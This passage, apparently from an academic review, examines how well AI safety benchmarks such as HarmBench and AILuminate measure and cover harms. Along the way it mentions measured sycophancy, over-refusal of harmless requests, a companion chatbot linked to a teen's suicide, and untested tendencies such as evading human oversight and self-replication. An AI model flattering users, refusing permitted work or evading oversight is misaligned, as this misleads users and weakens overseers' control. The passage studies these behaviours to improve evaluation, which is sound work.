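Prompt length, as well as subject, may have affected the grouping. Prompts from GretelAI and WildGuardMix had median lengths of over 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three datasets. The embeddings could have reflected the style and detail of the longer prompts. Bennion and colleagues warn that differences in length may complicate the results.

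Bennion and colleagues' claim that the prompts fall naturally into six harm categories is stronger than the evidence supports. K-means always divides data into the number of groups it is given, even if the data has no natural boundaries. GPT-4 then named the groups using categories from AEGIS 2.0, one of the five benchmarks. It could have answered "Other" but never did, so every name came from that list, and the names are not evidence that someone working without it would have arrived at the same categories.

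Even a perfect grouping of the prompts would show only what they are about. A request to explain how stalkers find people and a request to find a particular woman's address might fall in the same group, although many judges would want a model to answer the first and refuse the second. Clustering is useful for finding subjects that a benchmark covers too little, but someone has to assess the responses to decide where acceptable help ends.

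### The categories inside HarmBench

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) checked whether the categories within one benchmark, HarmBench, correspond to separate tendencies in the models. They used published results for 81 models on 398 prompts. HarmBench classifies its prompts by harm, with seven categories such as cybercrime and harassment, and by type of request, with three categories: direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text.

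They used item response theory, which researchers developed for educational tests. In its basic form here, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's tendency to pass, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. If HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, one θ for each model should be enough. If its categories measure different tendencies, each model needs a separate θ for each category.

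Stewart and colleagues fitted both versions to 80% of the responses and predicted the other 20%, repeating this with five random splits. They measured prediction error with log-loss, where lower is better.

| Assumption | Average log-loss |
|---|---|
| One tendency (best version) | 0.322 |
| One for each of the three request types | 0.258 |
| One for each of the seven harm categories | 0.255 |

A single tendency is clearly not enough to predict the responses, but the seven harm categories predict them hardly any better than the three request types do. The difference is smaller than the variation across the five divisions. Copyright is a category in both schemes, so the comparison depends on the other 298 prompts. For these, knowing which of six harms a prompt concerned was about as useful for predicting responses as knowing whether the request was direct or part of a longer scenario.

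Copyright was the most distinct harm category. Its correlations with the other six ranged from 0.34 to 0.64, while the correlations among those six were often between 0.65 and 0.85. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. Copyright doesn't explain the whole result, because separating direct requests from longer scenarios still improved the predictions slightly after they removed it (0.278 against 0.293).

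Combining all the prompts into one score can also distort comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall tendency to refuse, and found that they passed at different rates on 13 prompts. When they matched the models separately within each request type, only one prompt still showed a difference. They caution that this matching could also have hidden real differences.

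HarmBench's harm categories are therefore only partly separate dimensions of model behaviour, so a tester shouldn't treat its seven category scores as independent evidence about a model. The categories can still be useful for classifying harm. Cybercrime and harassment hurt people in different ways even if the same models tend to refuse both, and a company deciding which victims to help needs to distinguish them.

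The audit also depends on how the published results were scored. Two language models had judged each response, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only if both gave it the highest mark. A more lenient threshold or HarmBench's original judge might produce a different structure.

### Whether an overall safety score generalizes

Developers often average several benchmarks into one safety score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, examined whether such an average would rank models similarly with different benchmarks. The study tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a task into parts. Exclusions left 60,112 scored responses.

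Gringras measured reliability with a generalizability coefficient:

G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(error))

V(model) is the variation between models that stays the same across benchmarks and scaffolds. V(error) is the variation that remains, after averaging over the benchmarks and scaffolds tested, because models do better on some than on others. If G were 1, other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind would give the models the same relative scores.

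The estimate of G was 0.251, so V(error) was about three times as large as V(model). Much of V(error) came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. Gringras estimates that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to about 0.51.

The figure is very uncertain because the calculation uses only five models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be anywhere from useless to very reliable. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as finding almost no generalizability. The estimate was 0.00 before Gringras excluded faulty records, including 2,000 answered by the wrong version of Google's Gemini, but the corrected result doesn't justify such a firm conclusion.

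A low G also wouldn't show that benchmarks with the same category names disagree, because the four benchmarks were meant to measure different properties. For example, a truthful model can still be biased. The coefficient is a reason to be cautious about averaging such scores, even if each benchmark measures its own property well.

A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to measuring one category by two methods. Gringras gave five models the same 70 questions about sycophancy, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. The average share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% on multiple choice and 53.3% on open questions. GPT-5.2 scored highest on multiple choice (57.1%), but Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on open questions (75%). A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a language model judged the open ones, so the experiment can't separate differences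 in the models' behavior from differences in scoring.

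## What a safety evaluation can claim to cover

A developer who says that an evaluation "covers" self-harm could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What would show it for self-harm |
|---|---|
| The category is named | The evaluation's taxonomy has a heading and a definition for self-harm |
| The category has test items | Some of the prompts are about self-harm |
| The items sample the category well | The prompts represent the ways self-harm comes up in real use, including long conversations |
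| The score tells models apart | A model that helps users hurt themselves scores clearly worse than one that doesn't |

A safety evaluation may not test every hazard its taxonomy names. The MLCommons taxonomy of 2024 named 13 hazards but had tests for only seven. Its successor, AILuminate, has tests for every hazard it names. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official set of 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, and a practice set of the same size.

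How well those prompts sample each hazard is a question of content validity, the psychologists' term for how well a test's items represent everything the test is meant to measure. An arithmetic exam with only addition questions has poor content validity, even if each question is good. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts for "nonviolent crimes", which includes six kinds of crime, from drug offences to hacking, and the same number for "defamation", which means false and damaging statements about living people. Half the prompts are written as if by people who ask outright for something harmful, and half as if by people who try a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None are written as if by an expert attacker, and every conversation ends after one reply.

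The scoring rule can also narrow what a test measures. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, AILuminate's annotators check whether the response contains a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is correct. A chatbot that told a parent to give a toddler several times the safe dose of paracetamol would pass in this category if it also told the parent to consult a doctor.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell connect such problems to a framework by Wallach and colleagues (2025), which separates four levels of measurement. For privacy, these would be the loose everyday idea, a written definition, the prompts and judge that apply the definition, and the resulting score. A mistake can enter at each step between levels, so a good definition doesn't guarantee a meaningful score. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also cite a review by Bean and colleagues (2025) of 445 benchmarks, which found that nearly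 all had weaknesses in how they defined their concept, turned it into a test or supported their claims. Those benchmarks test capabilities, so the finding is only indirect evidence about safety tests.

A benchmark can have well-chosen prompts and still fail to tell models apart. The scorer for ForbiddenQuestions, for example, classed 97% of responses as unsafe. AILuminate's grades can also hide differences. According to MLCommons, a model is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe responses as a reference system, so one "Good" model may give three times as many as another. Identical scores are uninformative only if the models behave differently and the test can't detect it. If every model refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, they should all get the same score.

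### Why a percentage needs a reference list

AILuminate covers all 12 hazards on its own list, but its coverage looks very different when measured against the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository or the 47 subcategories that Rowe and colleagues derived from Reddit posts. The table gives one possible matching, based on AILuminate's written definitions. An asterisk marks a partial match, where AILuminate's definition includes only part of what the other category describes.

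| AILuminate hazard | MIT subdomains | Reddit subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Toxic content; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | None |
| Sex-related crimes | Toxic content | Deepfakes* |
| Child sexual exploitation | Toxic content | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | Toxic content | Severe mental health crises* |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; dangerous capabilities* | None |
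| Nonviolent crimes | Fraud and targeted manipulation; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; dangerous capabilities* | Fraud and scams; AI-assisted malware |
| Intellectual property | Devaluation of human effort* | Copying of artistic style*; use of copyrighted code* |
| Privacy | Loss of privacy | Exposure of personal information; leaked credentials* |
| Defamation | False or misleading information* | Factual hallucinations* |
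| Hate | Toxic content | None |
| Sexual content | Toxic content | None |
| Specialized advice | Overreliance and unsafe use*; false or misleading information* | Addiction, dependency and over-reliance* |

Other people would make some of these judgements differently. Unfair discrimination has no match because MLCommons excludes bias, saying that testing for it requires longer context or repeated interactions. Attacks on AI systems have no match because MLCommons tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) in a separate benchmark that is still a draft.

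Counting the matches gives the following results. A broad heading counts as covered if anything beneath it does.

| Reference list | Full matches only | Full and partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate's 12 hazards | 12 (100%) | 12 (100%) |
| MIT's 7 domains | 3 (43%) | 7 (100%) |
| MIT's 24 subdomains | 4 (17%) | 8 (33%) |
| Reddit's 12 categories | 3 (25%) | 7 (58%) |
| Reddit's 47 subcategories | 3 (6%) | 10 (21%) |

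The same benchmark therefore covers anywhere from 6% to 100% of the AI harms on a list, depending on which list is used, how detailed it is, and how partial matches are counted. Someone could accurately claim either that the benchmark addresses all seven domains of the MIT taxonomy or that it fully covers only one in six of the subdomains.

A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean a safety test is flawed. Eight of the Reddit subcategories concern software faults and user frustration, which few people would expect a safety test to include. Without them, AILuminate's coverage of the Reddit list rises from 21% to 26%. The Reddit list also has no subcategory for weapons or hate speech. Each category counts equally, so a test for nerve gas adds no more to the percentage than a test for leaked passwords.

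A benchmark's coverage percentage can change when the reference list is revised, even if the benchmark stays the same. Slattery and colleagues added AI welfare to the MIT taxonomy only after coding a further batch of risks. Without it, AILuminate would match eight of 23 subdomains (35%) instead of eight of 24 (33%). The difference is small, but a coverage percentage should still state which version of the taxonomy it uses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, calls its data collections "living datasets" and tells AI assistants to check the current pages before making claims about coverage.

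### Estimating what is on neither list

A benchmark could match every category on both reference lists and still miss harms that neither contains. Ecologists have a similar problem estimating how many fish are in a lake, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If two-thirds of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about two-thirds of the fish in the lake.

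In principle, the same reasoning could apply to two independent lists of harms:

estimated total = (harms on list A × harms on list B) / harms on both

In an invented example, list A has 40 harms, list B has 30, and 20 are on both. List A therefore contains two-thirds of the harms on list B. If it also contains two-thirds of all harms, the total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two lists together have 50 different harms, so about ten are on neither.

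The estimate depends on the builders of list B having worked independently of list A. The table shows how the estimate changes if they found the same harms but also copied some from list A.

| What the builders of list B did | Harms on B | Harms on both | Estimated total | Estimated on neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 30 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Also copied ten harms from A | 40 | 30 | 53 | 3 |
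| Also copied the rest of A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 0 |

Copying increases the overlap between taxonomies without anyone having looked for new harms, which makes the lists seem nearly complete. An estimate of the total number of harms based on two taxonomies that both derive from DeepMind's would therefore be too low. It would also be too low if some harms are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to see, because both teams would find the obvious ones.

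Other problems push the estimate up. Experts are good at imagining catastrophes and Reddit users at describing everyday problems, so their lists will overlap less than two random samples would. This makes the number of missing harms look larger. Failing to notice that two headings describe the same harm has the same effect.

Capture-recapture also needs both lists to use the same units, and the MIT and Reddit lists don't. Rowe and colleagues matched the single MIT subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" to two whole Reddit categories and part of a third. That match could count as one shared harm or as nine, and the estimated total would change with the choice. With the current lists, the method is more useful for explaining why a large overlap can be misleading than for estimating the total.

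### What happened to children

Evaluators can also check coverage against reported incidents by asking whether a test would have detected what went wrong. Jiao and colleagues argue from 1,331 incidents involving children that current benchmarks would miss much of the harm, though they did not test any models. Their taxonomy has 11 categories of harm to the individual child.

| Harm to the child | Incidents | Most common type |
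|---|---|---|
| Representation, dignity and social identity | 475 | Sexualization (316) |
| Psychological | 409 | Addiction or compulsive use (79) |
| Autonomy | 135 | Loss of rights and freedoms |
| Physical and health | 85 | Bodily injury |
| Privacy, identity and information security | 75 | Loss of privacy |
| Six other categories | 40 | |
| Reports too vague to categorize | 112 | |

Sexualization and sexual exploitation together account for 447 of the 1,331 incidents, about a third. Jiao and colleagues warn that this share reflects what gets reported. Most of the incidents (1,143, or 86%) also come from one source, the OECD's automated news monitor.

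Jiao and colleagues conclude that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm, because benchmarks test the model and most of the failures they coded were not in the model. They classed 59% of the incidents as failures in how people deployed or governed a system, such as putting a chatbot that discusses adult topics into an app popular with 13-year-olds. Another 22% were misuse, 15% were faults in the model's behaviour, and 4% were poor handling of data.

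That conclusion is probably right, but these percentages are a poor measure of the gap. Jiao and colleagues did not run a benchmark or match any benchmark's prompts to the incidents, and they treat findings based on failure modes as provisional because their coders often disagreed. A failure mode also doesn't show whether a test could have revealed the problem. For example, "malicious use" describes what a person did, but many safety benchmarks consist largely of malicious requests.

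Three of the incidents show what a benchmark could and couldn't have detected:

- In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues code this as malicious use, but a tester could easily have checked whether the app would undress a photograph of a schoolgirl. AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts about child sexual exploitation, but they test chatbots that reply in text.
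- A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a character on the companion app Character.AI. A test that judges one reply at a time could have missed the danger even with thousands of prompts about suicide, since no single reply had to be unacceptable.
- Police handcuffed the student near Baltimore whose bag of crisps an AI detector had mistaken for a gun. Testing the detector could have revealed that it made such errors. It could not have revealed that the school would call armed police before a person had checked the image.

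In the first two cases, AILuminate lists the relevant hazard and has prompts for it, but the prompts don't resemble what happened. More headings would not help, because a tester would need images in one case and conversations lasting weeks in the other.

### Claims in company documents and in rules

Companies choose which test results to publish. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed technical reports, model cards and research papers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and listed 23 benchmarks the companies commonly used. Only MMLU, a general-knowledge test, appeared in documents from all five. The bias benchmark BBQ appeared in documents from two, so a reader could not have compared all five companies on bias from what they published, whatever each company said it covered.

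Ghosh and colleagues introduce AILuminate as the first "comprehensive" industry-standard benchmark for assessing the risk and reliability of AI products. They also say that people should interpret its results strictly within specific hazard categories and uses, and that no evaluation can guarantee safety. These caveats are more accurate than the broad claim, but a buyer is likely to remember the word "comprehensive".

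Regulators have reference lists of their own. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, prioritizes four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of human control over a model

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public index that grades 18 models on these four risks, using 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. Every risk has test items, so the index covers all four in that sense, but how well the items represent each risk is harder to judge. The team used the MIT repository to link benchmarks to harms and harms to the four risks, and acknowledges that reasonable experts may disagree about which benchmarks provide the best evidence.

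The team also reworded the items and placed them in simulated workplaces to see whether models behaved consistently. Scores were 14 to 37 points lower when they counted only a model's worst result for each item instead of its average. A single wording is therefore a poor sample of a risk, although some of this drop would occur even if wording had no effect, because the lowest of several results can't be higher than their average. A human checker judged that 17% of the rewritten items no longer tested the same harm, with the most such changes in harmful manipulation.

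Prandi and colleagues compared benchmarks with a different part of the same code, which lists capabilities and tendencies that could make a model dangerous. They matched 194,955 benchmark questions to 13 capabilities and nine tendencies. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

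"Zero coverage" describes only the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined. MMLU supplied 59% of the questions and BBQ another 30%, and neither was designed to test whether a model would escape human control. The figure for hallucination overstates coverage for a similar reason. Only TruthfulQA, with 790 questions, was designed to draw out false statements, so most of the matches must come from questions written to test something else. The study shows that a company can't use general-knowledge tests as evidence about loss of control, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for it.

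A company could therefore claim to cover all four of the code's systemic risks while testing few of the 22 capabilities and tendencies. Legal requirements to run evaluations allow this. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that the AI Act, California's SB 53 and the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 all emphasize evaluation but often don't specify what makes an evaluation valid for a particular claim. Developers can still choose the prompts, the scorer and the threshold for an unsafe response.

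Researchers have also started to measure what the rules cover. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced that researchers at MIT had mapped more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents to taxonomies of risks, industry sectors and stages of an AI system's life. A map like this can help a lawmaker find risks that few documents mention. But a document can mention a risk without requiring anyone to test for it, and a required test may not be any good.

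### What a defensible claim would state

A coverage claim is easier to check if it names the reference taxonomy and its version, says what it counts, and lists what it leaves out. An evaluator could count categories, prompts or real cases, and each would give a different percentage. For AILuminate, such a claim might read as follows, with an invented figure in the last sentence:

Version 1.0 tests English-language chatbots on the 12 hazards in its own assessment standard, with 1,000 single prompts for each. It does not test bias, images, long conversations or whether specialist advice is correct. Of 100 chatbot incidents drawn at random from the AI Incident Database, 38 involved a hazard in a form similar to one the prompts test.

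MLCommons already publishes nearly everything in the first two sentences. The third adds a check against a different kind of source. Comparing AILuminate with another taxonomy written by experts would add less, because the builders may have read the same papers. Comparing the prompts with incidents shows whether they resemble things that have happened, but common harms appear in incident records more often than rare ones. For a harm that rarely makes the news, user reports or transcripts would be a better check. For a catastrophe that has never happened, an evaluator would have to rely on experts outside the team that wrote the test.

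The exclusions need to be easy to find. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their index and rate how well they understood it. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The participants were a convenience sample rating their own understanding, so the true numbers could be lower. The index already links each score to its benchmarks and their limitations, which suggests that a link isn't enough. A short statement of the exclusions beside the score would be harder to miss.

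### The case for a fixed list

One objection is that buyers and regulators need a common list. If each developer chooses a reference taxonomy and explains its exclusions, their claims may all be honest but impossible to compare. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, argued for standard tests after finding that developers reported results from narrow and idiosyncratic sets of benchmarks. They cited a review which found that developers had used only 12 of 102 published safety benchmarks to evaluate leading models. They ran 24 models on the same five benchmarks, which covered six categories of risk. Ghosh and colleagues also regard an agreed set of hazards as the essential first step towards minimum safety requirements.

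This is a good argument for giving every chatbot the same test, but not for treating the test's categories as all the harms that matter. Two chatbots can be compared fairly on 12 hazards even if there are 50 others, provided nobody describes the result as their overall safety. A common list of categories isn't enough for comparison, since benchmarks that share a category name can rank models quite differently. Developers would also need to use the same prompts and scorer.

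Developers will concentrate on whatever a fixed test measures, and may train their models on its questions. To guard against such training, MLCommons keeps its official prompts confidential and has reserve prompts to rotate in. But its 12 harm categories are public, and a developer with limited time has little reason to work on a harm outside them.

A safety evaluation could keep a stable core of harms for comparison and publish a separate section for harms the core leaves out, drawn from recent incidents and user reports. Harms that keep appearing in the second section could move into the core in the next version. Vidgen and colleagues planned frequent, numbered updates of this kind that would add new hazards. Running both the old and new versions on the same models for a while would show how much of any change in scores came from changes to the test.
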